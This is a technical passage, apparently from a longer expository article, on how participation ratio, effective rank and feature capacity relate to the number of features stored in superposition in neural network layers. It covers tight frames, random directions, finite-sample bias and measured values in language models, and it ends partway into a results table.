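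Isotropy doesn't guarantee that a decoder can recover more features than there are neurons, however. The matrix $w_iw_i^{\top}$ is the same for $w_i$ and $-w_i$, so flipping a feature's direction doesn't change the covariance. Suppose each neuron stores two non-negative features of variance $v$. If their directions have opposite signs, as in the earlier one-neuron example, a ReLU decoder can recover both when they are sparse. If their directions have the same sign, the neuron holds only their sum, and no decoder can tell which of two identically distributed features was active. Both arrangements are tight frames with covariance $2vI$.

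### Random directions

Features need no special arrangement to produce a nearly flat spectrum. Suppose $n$ uncorrelated features of equal variance $v$ have directions of length 1 chosen independently and at random. The trace of $C$ is exactly $nv$. The trace of $C^2$ involves every pair of directions:

$$\operatorname{tr}(C^2)=v^2\sum_{i,j}(w_i^{\top}w_j)^2 = v^2\Big(n+\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i^{\top}w_j)^2\Big).$$

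The squared components of a length-1 vector along $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction favours no axis, so its expected squared overlap with any other direction is $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, which gives

$$\mathrm{PR}\approx\frac{n^2}{n+n(n-1)/m}=\frac{nm}{n+m-1}.$$

The result is approximate because the overlaps differ slightly between random draws. 512 directions already form more than 130,000 pairs, so the average over them is close to $1/m$. The table gives the values for a layer of 512 neurons.

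| Features, $n$ | PR with random directions | PR with the most even arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 512 |
| 5,120 | 466 | 512 |
| 51,200 | 507 | 512 |

Effective rank lies between PR and 512 in each row. With 512 random features, PR is half the width, because some directions happen to lie closer together than others. Adding features evens out these differences. The first tenfold increase in features adds 210 to PR and the second adds only 41, which is one reason PR is a poor basis for estimating $n$.

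A more general version of the formula covers the tight frame and the random directions together. If $q$ is the average squared overlap between different directions of length 1, and the variances are equal, then exactly

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)q}.$$

Perpendicular directions have $q = 0$ and a PR of $n$. Random directions have $q \approx 1/m$. A tight frame has the minimum possible value, $q = (n-m)/(m(n-1))$, which gives a PR of $m$. For 51,200 features and 512 neurons, $q$ is 0.00195 for random directions and 0.00193 for a tight frame. When features greatly outnumber neurons, random directions have a $q$ close to the minimum.

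*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related calculation to compare two networks. Both hold the same $n$ features with equal variance, but each stores them using its own random $m \times n$ matrix. The expected trace of the squared covariance is $mn\,[(m+n-2)\sigma^4+\mu_4]$, where $\sigma^2$ and $\mu_4$ are the second and fourth moments of the matrix entries. If every entry is $\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, all feature directions have the same length, and the result is exactly the PR formula above.

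They use the trace to predict how alike the two networks appear under two standard linear measures, representational similarity analysis and linear centred kernel alignment. The score is about $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Two layers of 512 neurons that hold the same 5,120 features would score only about 0.09. They also find that two networks with only partly shared features can score higher than two with identical features, if the second pair compresses its features more heavily. Like PR, these measures depend on both which features are present and how they are arranged.

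### Features with unequal variances

Most features in a real layer are unlikely to have the same variance. If one of the pentagon's features has variance $4v$ and the other four keep variance $v$, the covariance becomes $2.5v\,I + 3v\,w_1w_1^{\top}$. Its eigenvalues are $5.5v$ and $2.5v$, so PR falls from 2 to 1.75.

For random directions, the derivation needs only a small change. Write $V = \sum_i v_i$ for the total variance. Then $\operatorname{tr}(C) = V$, and

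$$\operatorname{tr}(C^2)\approx\sum_i v_i^2+\frac1m\sum_{i\neq j}v_iv_j=\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\sum_i v_i^2+\frac{V^2}{m}.$$

Dividing by $V^2$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}\approx\frac1m+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

$n_{\text{eff}}$ is the PR of the feature variances, so it equals $n$ when all the variances are equal. PR is close to $m$ when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is much larger than $m$, and close to $n_{\text{eff}}$ when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is much smaller than $m$. In the second case, a wider layer would barely raise PR.

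Suppose 50,000 features have variances proportional to $1/i$, so that the second has half the variance of the first, the third has a third, and so on. The sum of $1/i$ up to 50,000 is 11.40, and the sum of $1/i^2$ is 1.645. This gives $n_{\text{eff}} = 11.40^2/1.645 = 79$, and for a layer of 512 neurons,

$$\mathrm{PR}\approx\frac{1}{1/512+0.998/79}\approx 69.$$

A layer with 69 perpendicular features of equal variance also has a PR of 69, despite having no superposition. A layer with a low PR can therefore have almost 100 features per neuron.

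PR depends strongly on how steeply the variances fall. The next table varies only the exponent $\alpha$ in $v_i \propto 1/i^{\alpha}$, still with 50,000 features and 512 neurons.

| Exponent, $\alpha$ | $n_{\text{eff}}$ | PR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 507 |
| 0.5 | 17,400 | 497 |
| 1 | 79 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

An exponent near 1 is plausible for language. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) find that the frequency of a token (a word or piece of a word) in text falls roughly as $1/i$, where $i$ is the token's frequency rank. If rare features take similar values when active, their variances are nearly proportional to their frequencies. Treating each token as one feature is a simplification, because hidden layers also represent more abstract properties, whose frequencies may follow a different pattern.

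In the same work, toy models trained on features with $1/i$ frequencies do reach heavy superposition. With 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, nearly every feature had a direction of substantial length in models trained without strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero. If those directions were random and equally long, a model with 100 dimensions would have a PR below 30, even though it represents about ten features per dimension.

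### Correlation, narrow directions and uncentred data

The covariance is nearly isotropic only if the features have similar variances, are at most weakly correlated, and have directions that spread over the whole space.

Suppose every pair of features has the same correlation $\rho$ and all the variances equal $v$. The covariance is then

$$C=v\big[(1-\rho)\,WW^{\top}+\rho\,ss^{\top}\big],\qquad s=\sum_i w_i.$$

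The extra term puts variance along one direction, the sum of all the feature directions. For random directions, the squared length of $s$ is about $n$. If $n$ is much larger than $m$, a share $\rho$ of the total variance lies along $s$ and the remaining share is spread evenly, so that

$$\mathrm{PR}\approx\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho^2}.$$

Mazzucato and colleagues' formula for equally correlated neurons has the same form. For 512 neurons, a correlation of 0.01 between features lowers PR from 512 to 487, and a correlation of 0.1 lowers it to 84.

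The effect depends on both the correlation and the arrangement of the directions. The pentagon's five directions add up to zero, so the extra term vanishes and PR stays at 2 for any positive correlation below 1. Trained networks can also adapt their directions to the correlations. Shi and colleagues report that features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little loss, while features that often occur together may need separate directions or may benefit from pointing the same way. PR therefore depends on $W$ as well as on the correlations in the data.

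Feature directions that lie close together concentrate the variance even when the features are uncorrelated. If five features of equal variance $v$ point at 0°, 10°, 20°, 30° and 40° in a plane, their covariance has eigenvalues of $4.71v$ and $0.29v$, so PR is 1.12. In a wide layer, thousands of features may lie within a 50-dimensional subspace. PR is then at most 50, regardless of the layer's width or how evenly the features spread within that subspace.

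A low PR can also be an artifact of the calculation. Some researchers may compute eigenvalues without first subtracting the mean activation $\bar h$, which replaces $C$ with $C+\bar h\bar h^{\top}$. Sparse features are often non-negative, so their means are positive and $\bar h$ is usually nonzero. For independent on-off features active with probability $p$, the mean activation is $ps$ and each feature has variance $p(1-p)$. With random directions, leaving the mean in has the same effect on PR as a correlation of $p$ between the features. In a layer of 512 neurons, PR falls to 487 at $p=0.01$ and to 84 at $p=0.1$.

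The effect is much larger if all the directions lean slightly the same way. Suppose 50,000 on-off features are each active on 1% of inputs, and their directions have an average overlap of 0.001. This lean hardly affects the centred covariance, which has a PR of about 507. But the feature means add up along the common direction, so $\bar h\bar h^{\top}$ contributes about a third of the uncentred matrix's trace and the uncentred PR is below 9. For the pentagon, centring makes no difference if the features have equal means, because the directions cancel and $\bar h$ is zero.

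### Feature capacity

PR measures dimensions in use, and a second quantity shows how overlapping features divide those dimensions between them. In their 2022 report on toy models, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. Scherlis and colleagues call it capacity, and Shi and colleagues show that the two definitions are algebraically identical:

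$$\kappa_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i^{\top}w_j)^2}.$$

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. If one of the others instead points in the same or exactly opposite direction, the denominator doubles and the capacity is $1/2$. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps of one direction with all five, including itself, add up to 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of $2/5$. The five capacities add up to 2, the dimension of the plane. Elhage and colleagues also found triangles and tetrahedra in trained toy models, whose features have capacities of $2/3$ and $3/4$.

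For uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, Scherlis and colleagues show that $\kappa_i$ is the squared correlation between feature $i$ and its reading $w_i^{\top}h$. It is therefore the share of the reading's variance that comes from the feature itself instead of from interference. The same interpretation holds for unequal variances if $a_i = \sqrt{v_i}\,w_i$ replaces $w_i$ in the formula. The covariance is then $C = \sum_i a_ia_i^{\top}$, which makes it possible to relate capacity to PR:

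$$\mathrm{PR}\;\le\;\sum_i\kappa_i\;\le\;\operatorname{rank}(C)\;\le\;m.$$

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. Let $\ell_i = \lVert a_i\rVert^2$, and let $d_i = \sum_j(a_i^{\top}a_j)^2$, so that $\kappa_i = \ell_i^2/d_i$. The $\ell_i$ add up to $\operatorname{tr}(C)$ and the $d_i$ add up to $\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$. Leaving out any feature whose $a_i$ is zero,

$$\operatorname{tr}(C)^2=\Big(\sum_i\frac{\ell_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}\,\sqrt{d_i}\Big)^2\le\sum_i\frac{\ell_i^2}{d_i}\;\sum_i d_i=\Big(\sum_i\kappa_i\Big)\operatorname{tr}(C^2).$$

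Dividing by $\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$ gives $\mathrm{PR}\le\sum_i\kappa_i$.

Scherlis and colleagues proved the upper limit on total capacity, and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a shorter proof. Note that $d_i = a_i^{\top}Ca_i$. Let $C^{+}$ be the pseudoinverse of $C$, which inverts it on the directions with nonzero variance and is zero on the rest. Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to $C^{1/2}a_i$ and $(C^{+})^{1/2}a_i$, gives

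$$\lVert a_i\rVert^4\le(a_i^{\top}Ca_i)\,(a_i^{\top}C^{+}a_i),$$

and therefore $\kappa_i\le a_i^{\top}C^{+}a_i$. Adding up the right-hand side over all features gives $\operatorname{tr}(C^{+}C)$, which is the rank of $C$.

The two inequalities can be strict for different reasons. Total capacity equals the rank when each $a_i$ is an eigenvector of $C$. Four perpendicular features with variances 10, 1, 1 and 1 meet this condition. Each has a dimension to itself, so their total capacity is 4, but their PR is 1.64 because most of the variance lies along one direction. When features have random directions and equal variance, each has a capacity of about $m/(n+m-1)$, so total capacity is approximately equal to PR, and both are below the rank. With 512 neurons and 51,200 features, each feature has about one hundredth of a dimension and the total is 507.

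In the example with $1/i$ variances, PR is 69, total capacity is a little over 300, and the width is 512, so both inequalities leave a wide gap. PR understates the number of dimensions the features occupy because the weaker features contribute little to the squared eigenvalues. Total capacity counts those dimensions more fully, but it can't exceed the width either. Adding features beyond that limit divides the dimensions into smaller fractions and can't raise the total further.

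### How close do trained toy models come to tight frames?

Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models on 1,024 equally important features, with widths from 16 to 512 and up to 99% of feature values equal to zero. The trained models used nearly all the capacity they had, with total capacity close to the width throughout. The shortfall was slightly larger when features were very sparse.

They prove that if total capacity exactly equals the width, the features divide into groups that occupy perpendicular parts of the space. Each group forms a tight frame, or a set of perpendicular directions, within its own part. In their example, features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and features for heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. If all five features have variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Total capacity is exactly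 3, but PR is 2.94 because the variance per dimension differs between the groups.

Larger differences between groups still lower PR only moderately. If half of a layer's dimensions each hold one feature, the other half each hold two features pointing in opposite directions, and all features have equal variance, PR is 90% of the width. In Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions belong to a single group. When no feature has a dimension to itself, that group fills the whole space. If the features also have equal variance, the covariance is isotropic and PR equals the width.

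Liu, Liu and Gore studied features with unequal frequencies, for which a perfectly even arrangement isn't optimal. They compared the trained feature vectors with an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame of equally long vectors in which every pair overlaps by the same amount. Such a frame can have at most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors in $m$ real dimensions. Among vectors longer than 1, the average squared overlap closely matched the theoretical minimum. The arrangement was much closer to an equiangular tight frame than the random vectors at the start of training were, though it didn't match one perfectly. Shorter vectors overlapped more.

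They also measured overlaps in the output weights of four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, where each token has its own direction. The average squared overlap was roughly $1/m$. Random directions have this average, but a tight frame with far more tokens than dimensions has nearly the same one. The measurement therefore suggests that the token directions are well spread, but doesn't show that training arranged them especially evenly. It also doesn't give the covariance of the activations, which depends on how much each feature varies.

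*Emergent phases of superposition* reports that feature directions had nearly equal lengths when all features were equally frequent and the layer was wide enough to represent them all. When frequencies differed moderately, the more frequent features took up more of the available dimensions and so received less interference. Their directions were also slightly shorter, which partly offsets their larger variance. One experiment had 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, with frequency falling as $1/i^{0.2}$. If the directions were random and equally long, this unevenness would lower PR only from 909 to about 904.

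## Can the number of features be worked out from the covariance?

The covariance matrix gives only a minimum for the number of features, which is its rank. Any larger number of features can produce exactly the same matrix if their directions are chosen suitably. Extra assumptions about the features' scale or directions can make it possible to calculate the number from the covariance, but the result is only as reliable as those assumptions.

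### One covariance, any number of features

Suppose $C$ is a full-rank covariance matrix for $m$ neurons, and $n$ is any number at least as large as $m$. Let $C^{1/2}$ be the symmetric matrix whose square is $C$. Let $Q$ be any $m \times n$ matrix whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so that $QQ^{\top} = I$. Such a matrix exists because $n$-dimensional space has room for $m$ perpendicular directions. Now take $n$ uncorrelated features of variance 1, and let their directions be the columns of

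$$W = C^{1/2}Q.$$

The covariance of the activations is then

$$WW^{\top} = C^{1/2}\,QQ^{\top}C^{1/2} = C.$$

The result is the same for every $n$. A layer of 512 neurons could have this covariance with 512, 513 or a million features, and PR, effective rank and every other function of $C$ would be the same in each case. If $C$ has rank $r < m$, the same construction works inside the $r$-dimensional space that contains the data, for any $n \ge r$. Since the rank never exceeds the number of features, a noise-free covariance implies only that $n \ge r$.

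The additional features can all have different directions, since a randomly chosen $Q$ has no zero columns and no two parallel ones. The features can also be recoverable. A decoder that knows $W$ can multiply the activations by $C^{-1/2}$ to get $Qf$, then recover any features that are recoverable from $Qf$. For example, $Q$ can be a rescaled version of the tight frame of 51,200 directions in 512 dimensions, from which a threshold decoder can identify sparse features if few enough are active at once. Every full-rank covariance of 512 neurons, however uneven its spectrum, is therefore compatible with heavy superposition. It is also compatible with only 512 features, since $Q$ can be the identity matrix. Noise would make recovery harder, because $C^{-1/2}$ magnifies it along directions with little variance.

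A closely related problem arises in factor analysis, which explains the correlations between measured variables by hidden factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes this "factor rotation" problem. If the factors are uncorrelated Gaussian variables of equal variance, rotating them gives different factors but the same distribution of data. The construction above shows that the number of factors can be ambiguous too, not just their directions. With Gaussian features, the activations are Gaussian with covariance $C$ for every $n$, so no statistic could reveal $n$. Independent component analysis can resolve the rotation when the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, but it needs information beyond the covariance.

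Factor analysts do estimate a number of factors from covariance matrices. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) defines this number as $\operatorname{rank}(C-\Psi)$, where $\Psi$ is the noise covariance. The number is unique because it counts dimensions, so it can't exceed the number of measured variables. For the five pentagon features in a noiseless two-neuron layer, it is two.

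### Assuming that all features are equally strong

One might hope to rule out most values of $n$ by assuming that every feature is equally strong. Define the strength of a feature as $s_i = v_i\lVert w_i\rVert^2$, the variance it adds to the layer. Fickus, Marks and Poteet (2014), in *A generalized Schur-Horn theorem and optimal frame completions*, explain which strengths are compatible with a given spectrum. With both lists in decreasing order and $n \ge m$, a suitable set of directions exists exactly when the strengths and the eigenvalues have the same total and

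$$\sum_{i=1}^{j}s_i \le \sum_{i=1}^{j}\lambda_i \qquad\text{for } j=1,\dots,m.$$

The inequalities are necessary because the $j$ strongest features span at most $j$ dimensions, and no $j$-dimensional subspace contains more variance than the sum of the top $j$ eigenvalues. The Schur–Horn theorem shows that they are also sufficient.

If all $n$ features have the same strength, that strength is $\operatorname{tr}(C)/n$. The inequalities then hold for every $n \ge m$, because the average of the $j$ largest eigenvalues is at least $\operatorname{tr}(C)/m$, which is at least $\operatorname{tr}(C)/n$. Assuming equal strengths therefore doesn't rule out any $n \ge m$.

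The pair of neurons whose covariance has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 is an example. Each row of the table describes a set of equally strong, uncorrelated features that produces this covariance and its PR of 1.22. Angles are measured from the first principal direction.

| Number of features | Strength of each | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $-18.4°$ and $18.4°$ |
| 3 | 0.667 | $-22.8°$, $0°$ and $22.8°$ |
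| 1,000 | 0.002 | spread evenly from about $-32.4°$ to $32.4°$ |

Even if $n$ is known, the directions remain largely undetermined. In *Constructing finite frames of a given spectrum and set of lengths*, Cahill, Fickus and colleagues (2011) give a procedure that can construct every arrangement with a given spectrum and given lengths. It adds the vectors one at a time and chooses how the eigenvalues grow at each step. They also cite a formula showing that tight frames of $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions have $(m-1)(n-m-1)$ free continuous parameters, when arrangements that differ only by a rotation of the whole set count as the same.

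Five directions in a plane leave two free parameters, so the pentagon is one of infinitely many arrangements with the same covariance. Another is a triangle plus a perpendicular pair, with the pair at any angle to the triangle. The triangle contributes $1.5I$ to the covariance and the pair contributes $I$, which add up to the pentagon's $2.5I$. For 51,200 directions in 512 dimensions, there are about 26 million free parameters.

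If every feature has a strength of at least $s$, the number of features $n$ is at most $\operatorname{tr}(C)/s$. To use this limit, a researcher needs to know how strong the weakest feature is.

### The trace as a count

If every feature has variance 1 and a direction of length 1, each adds 1 to the trace, so $\operatorname{tr}(C) = n$. In the rock-paper-scissors and heads-tails example from Ivanov and colleagues, the eigenvalues 2, 1.5 and 1.5 add up to 5, the correct number of features. PR is 2.94 and effective rank is 2.97, both close to 3, the number of dimensions.

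PR and effective rank cannot recover the number of features from the trace because they depend only on each eigenvalue's share of it. Multiplying all the activations by 10 raises the trace from 5 to 500 but leaves both measures unchanged. This is usually an advantage, since the overall scale of a layer's activations is weak evidence of how many directions they use.

The trace gives the number of features only if the typical feature strength is known. Three perpendicular features with strengths 2, 1.5 and 1.5 produce the same covariance as the five game features, with a trace of 5. The typical strength can't be worked out from the activations. Halving a feature's direction and doubling its values leaves every activation unchanged, so even the split between its length and variance is a convention.

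Two simple attempts to choose a unit show how far the count can be off:

- **One unit per active feature.** For on-off features with directions of length 1, each active with a small probability $p$, the trace is $np(1-p)$. This is close to the average number of features active at once. It is about 20 both for 10,000 features active on 0.2% of inputs and for 1,000 features active on 2%.
- **The strongest feature as the unit.** If 50,000 features have strengths proportional to $1/i$, their total is only 11.4 times the strength of the first. Dividing the trace by that strength gives about 11 features.

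Toy models avoid this problem because their training objective sets the unit. In Elhage and colleagues' model, the decoder reads features back with the same matrix that stored them. The reading of feature $i$ contains $\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i$, so training for accurate readings pushes the length of $w_i$ to near 1 for any feature the model represents. The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, which is the sum of the squared entries of $W$, equals the sum of these squared lengths, so it approximates the number of represented features. Elhage and colleagues used $m/\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ to measure dimensions per feature.

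*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tests the inverse, $\lVert W\rVert_F^2/m$, as a simple measure of features per neuron. The researchers trained 100 toy models to store 20 features in five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. Applied to the models' own weights, the measure correlated at 0.99 with the reference values for superposition.

The researchers then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each model's activations and applied the same formula to the SAE's weights. This is closer to working with a real network, where the true $W$ is unknown. The results ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 features per neuron, instead of the expected 1 to 4. For a layer of five neurons, that means 0.5 to 3.5 features instead of 5 to 20. The results were also not linearly related to the reference values, so multiplying them by a constant would not have corrected them. The researchers attribute the failure to the SAE's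 sparsity penalty, which changes the statistics of the weights.

Many researchers instead fix the length of every SAE dictionary direction at 1. This convention produces a different failure, because the squared Frobenius norm of the dictionary is then exactly $K$, the number of latents the researcher chose before training.

Some measures avoid the problem of scale by starting from known features. The count in *Emergent phases of superposition* applies the PR formula to the lengths of the feature directions, so it doesn't change if all the lengths double. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) defines a superposition index as the number of features divided by the effective rank of the matrix that contains their directions, calculated from its singular values. For the five game features, the index is $5/2.99 = 1.67$. The directions come from average activations or from probes, which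 are simple classifiers trained to detect a chosen property. The effective rank supplies only the number of dimensions in this ratio. The number of features is how many the researchers chose to look for, so the index can't reveal any others.

### What the spectrum adds when the directions are known

When the feature directions are known, the spectrum can help describe how the features share the space. Ivanov and colleagues analyse the frame operator, $F = WW^{\top}$, which equals $C$ if the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Renumbering the features rearranges the matrix of inner products, $W^{\top}W$, and can hide groups of related features, but it leaves $F$ unchanged.

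The eigenspaces of $F$ are the subspaces in which all directions share the same eigenvalue. For the game features, they are a plane with eigenvalue 1.5 and a perpendicular line with eigenvalue 2. Ivanov and colleagues describe each feature by its spectral measure, which gives the share of its squared length in each eigenspace. If $P_e$ projects onto eigenspace $e$, feature $i$ has the shares

$$p_{i,e} = \frac{\lVert P_e w_i\rVert^2}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2},$$

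and its capacity is its squared length divided by a weighted average of the eigenvalues:

$$\kappa_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_e p_{i,e}\,\lambda_e}.$$

Rock lies entirely in the plane and heads lies entirely on the line, so the formula gives their capacities as $1/1.5 = 2/3$ and $1/2$. If all the features have length 1 and each lies in a single eigenspace, the number of features in an eigenspace is its eigenvalue times its dimension. This gives $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ features in the plane and $2 \times 1 = 2$ on the line.

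These conclusions don't follow from $F$ alone, because a different set of five length-1 directions has exactly the same frame operator. In this set, all five directions are at an angle of 50.8° to the line and evenly spaced around it, forming a cone. Each direction has a squared component of 0.4 along the line and 0.6 in the plane. The squared components add up to $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ along the line and $2.5 \times 0.6 = 1.5$ along each axis of the plane. The cross terms cancel because the directions are evenly spaced.

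| | Triangle and opposite pair | Cone |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of $F$ | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Share of a feature's squared length on the line | 0 or 1 | 0.4 |
| Capacity of each feature | $2/3$ (triangle), $1/2$ (pair) | 0.588 |
| Total capacity | 3 | 2.94 |
| Pairs of features that overlap | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Rock doesn't interfere with heads in the first arrangement, but in the cone every feature interferes with every other. The spectral measure distinguishes the two arrangements because it uses the individual directions $w_i$. The covariance gives the projections $P_e$ but not those directions.

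Even the spectral measure doesn't always determine the shape. All tight frames that fill a single eigenspace have the same spectral measure, and they usually come in infinite families. An exception is a tight frame of $d+1$ vectors of equal length in $d$ dimensions, which must be a regular simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, up to rotating the whole set and reversing individual vectors. For other shapes, Ivanov and colleagues compare the eigenspaces of $W^{\top}W$ with those of known symmetric arrangements.

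A researcher who has the feature matrix $W$ can count the features by counting its nonzero columns. The spectral analysis adds information about how the features are arranged. In a trained network, the columns of an ordinary weight matrix correspond to input neurons, which need not be features. Ivanov and colleagues note that their full reconstruction of the geometry requires total capacity to reach its limit, a condition they have verified only in toy models.

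### Assuming random directions

Another possible assumption is that the features are uncorrelated, equally strong and have random directions. In that case PR is approximately $nm/(n+m-1)$, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{\mathrm{PR}\,(m-1)}{m-\mathrm{PR}}.$$

The denominator is the gap between PR and the width. For 51,200 features in 512 neurons, PR is 506.9 and the gap is only 5.1. If the measured PR is 1% too low, it is 501.9 and the gap doubles to 10.1. The formula then gives about 25,300 features, half the true number. If the measured PR is more than 1% too high, it exceeds 512 and the formula gives a negative answer.

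More generally, a small relative error in PR causes a relative error in $n$ that is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{m}{m-\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{n+m-1}{m-1} \approx \frac{n}{m}+1.$$

The factor is 101 in this example. The formula is therefore least reliable when a layer has many features per neuron.

Small departures from the assumptions matter for the same reason. If every pair of the 51,200 features has a correlation of 0.01, PR falls to about 483 and the estimate falls to about 8,400. If the features have unequal strengths, the formula estimates $n_{\text{eff}}$ instead of $n$. For 50,000 features whose variances fall as $1/\sqrt{i}$, the estimate is about 17,400 even with a perfectly measured PR.

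Using too few inputs can easily produce an error of 1%. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* treats a recorded set of activations as a random sample of inputs and neurons from much larger populations. In the notation used here, with $T$ inputs and $m$ neurons, the measured PR follows

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\right] \approx \frac1T+\frac1m+\frac1\gamma,$$

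where $\gamma$ is the PR of the whole population. The derivation assumes that $T$, $m$ and $\gamma$ are large, that all inputs produce activation vectors of similar length, and that all neurons respond with similar overall strength. If the lengths differ between inputs, $T\psi$ replaces $T$, where $\psi$ is roughly the fraction of inputs that produce a strong response.

When every neuron in an artificial layer is recorded, only the inputs are sampled, and using $T$ inputs makes $1/\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}$ too high by about $1/T$. If the true PR is 507, measuring it with about 50,000 inputs gives a value 1% too low, and that error halves the estimated number of features, $n$. Estimating $n$ to within 10% would require an error of at most 0.1% in PR, which takes about 500,000 inputs if the bias is not corrected.

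### Correcting for unrecorded neurons

The bias arises because both parts of the PR formula are averages over pairs of inputs and pairs of neurons, and in a finite sample some pairs contain the same input or the same neuron twice. These repeated terms behave differently from the rest, but would have negligible weight in an infinite population. The estimator in the same paper removes them from both averages. Researchers can apply the correction to inputs, neurons or both.

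Correcting for inputs brings the result closer to the true PR of the layer. Correcting for neurons has a more surprising effect when features are in superposition. With enough inputs, the ordinary PR can be written in terms of the entries of the covariance matrix as

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} C_{aa}C_{bb}}{\sum_{a,b} C_{ab}^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ each run over all the neurons. The neuron correction leaves out the terms with $a = b$:

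$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{neuron}} = \frac{\sum_{a\ne b} C_{aa}C_{bb}}{\sum_{a\ne b} C_{ab}^2}.$$

If the neurons have equal variance, this is 1 divided by the average squared correlation between different neurons. It can exceed $m$ because those correlations can be arbitrarily close to zero.

For $n$ uncorrelated features of variance $v$ with random directions of length 1, each neuron has a variance of about $vn/m$. The covariance between two different neurons is

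$$C_{ab} = v\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ai}W_{bi}.$$

Its $n$ terms have random signs and a typical size of $v/m$, so its average square is about $v^2n/m^2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{neuron}} \approx \frac{(vn/m)^2}{v^2n/m^2} = n.$$

A more exact calculation gives about 51,400 for a layer with 51,200 features in 512 neurons, whose ordinary PR is 507. The sampling law leads to the same conclusion. With unlimited inputs, the random-direction formula is very nearly $1/\mathrm{PR} = 1/m + 1/n$ for $m$ neurons and $n$ features, so subtracting $1/m$ leaves $1/n$, the reciprocal of the number of features.

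The paper's synthetic test used a model of this kind. Each neuron was a random mixture of 50 independent Gaussian variables plus noise, and the estimator recovered a dimensionality of 50 over wide ranges of inputs and neurons. This result is not evidence of superposition, because the variables were not sparse and could not all have been recovered from a layer with fewer than 50 neurons, even without noise.

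The neuron-corrected value also depends heavily on the assumption of random directions. In a tight frame with features of equal variance, the covariance between any two neurons is zero, so the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite. This happens with 51,200 features in 512 neurons and with 512 features that each have their own neuron.

Rotating the activations can also change the estimate, even though it doesn't change the number of features, the overlaps between them or the ordinary PR. Two neurons with variance 1 and covariance 0.8 have a neuron-corrected PR of $1/0.64 = 1.56$. After a 45° rotation onto their principal directions, the variances are 1.8 and 0.2 and the covariance is zero, so the estimate is infinite. The same would happen to any layer with at least two nonzero eigenvalues if it were rotated onto its principal directions.

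Even without a rotation, the estimate is the same for any sets of features that produce the same $C$, because it is a function of $C$. Suppose 51,200 random features produce a covariance matrix for which the neuron-corrected PR is 51,400. By the construction at the start of this section, 512 features with the directions $W = C^{1/2}$ produce the same matrix and therefore the same estimate. Each of these directions lies almost along one neuron's axis, and the correlations between neurons are typically about 0.004. Using the estimate as a feature count therefore requires assuming that these tiny correlations come from randomly mixing many features.

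The paper doesn't discuss estimates above the number of neurons in an artificial layer. It says the neuron correction should make no difference there, because a researcher has access to every neuron. Its experiment with the language model Llama 3 is consistent with this. The experiment used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and activations from 4,096 neurons. Correcting for neurons alone was no better than using the ordinary PR, while correcting for inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both. The sampling law explains this result, because $1/483$ is more than eight times as large as $1/4096$.

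The neuron correction is large when PR is close to the width, as in heavy superposition with evenly spread features, and small when PR is far below it. For example, removing the $1/m$ term raises a PR of 40 in a layer of 4,096 neurons only to 40.4. The paper also derives a version of the estimator for finite populations, in which the researcher specifies the total number of neurons. When the sample includes all of them, this version restores the terms with $a=b$ at full weight, so its neuron correction disappears.

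## What do these measures report in trained networks?

In trained language models, published values range from about 25 to more than 90% of the layer's width. Much of this range comes from differences in the formula, the text and the treatment of a few extreme directions. Two papers can report a low value and a high value for the same spectrum.

### Measured values

In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream. At every layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective rank of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream.

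The residual stream in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B had an effective rank of 3,611, or 88% of its width of 4,096. The attention output in the same layer had an effective rank of about 2,500, or 61%. The researchers used 10 million activation vectors, subtracted the mean and applied the entropy formula to singular values. They excluded vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. Five repeats of the attention measurement, each on different tokens, agreed to within 0.1%.

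They made the same measurements in the middle layers of other models:

| Model | Width | Text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
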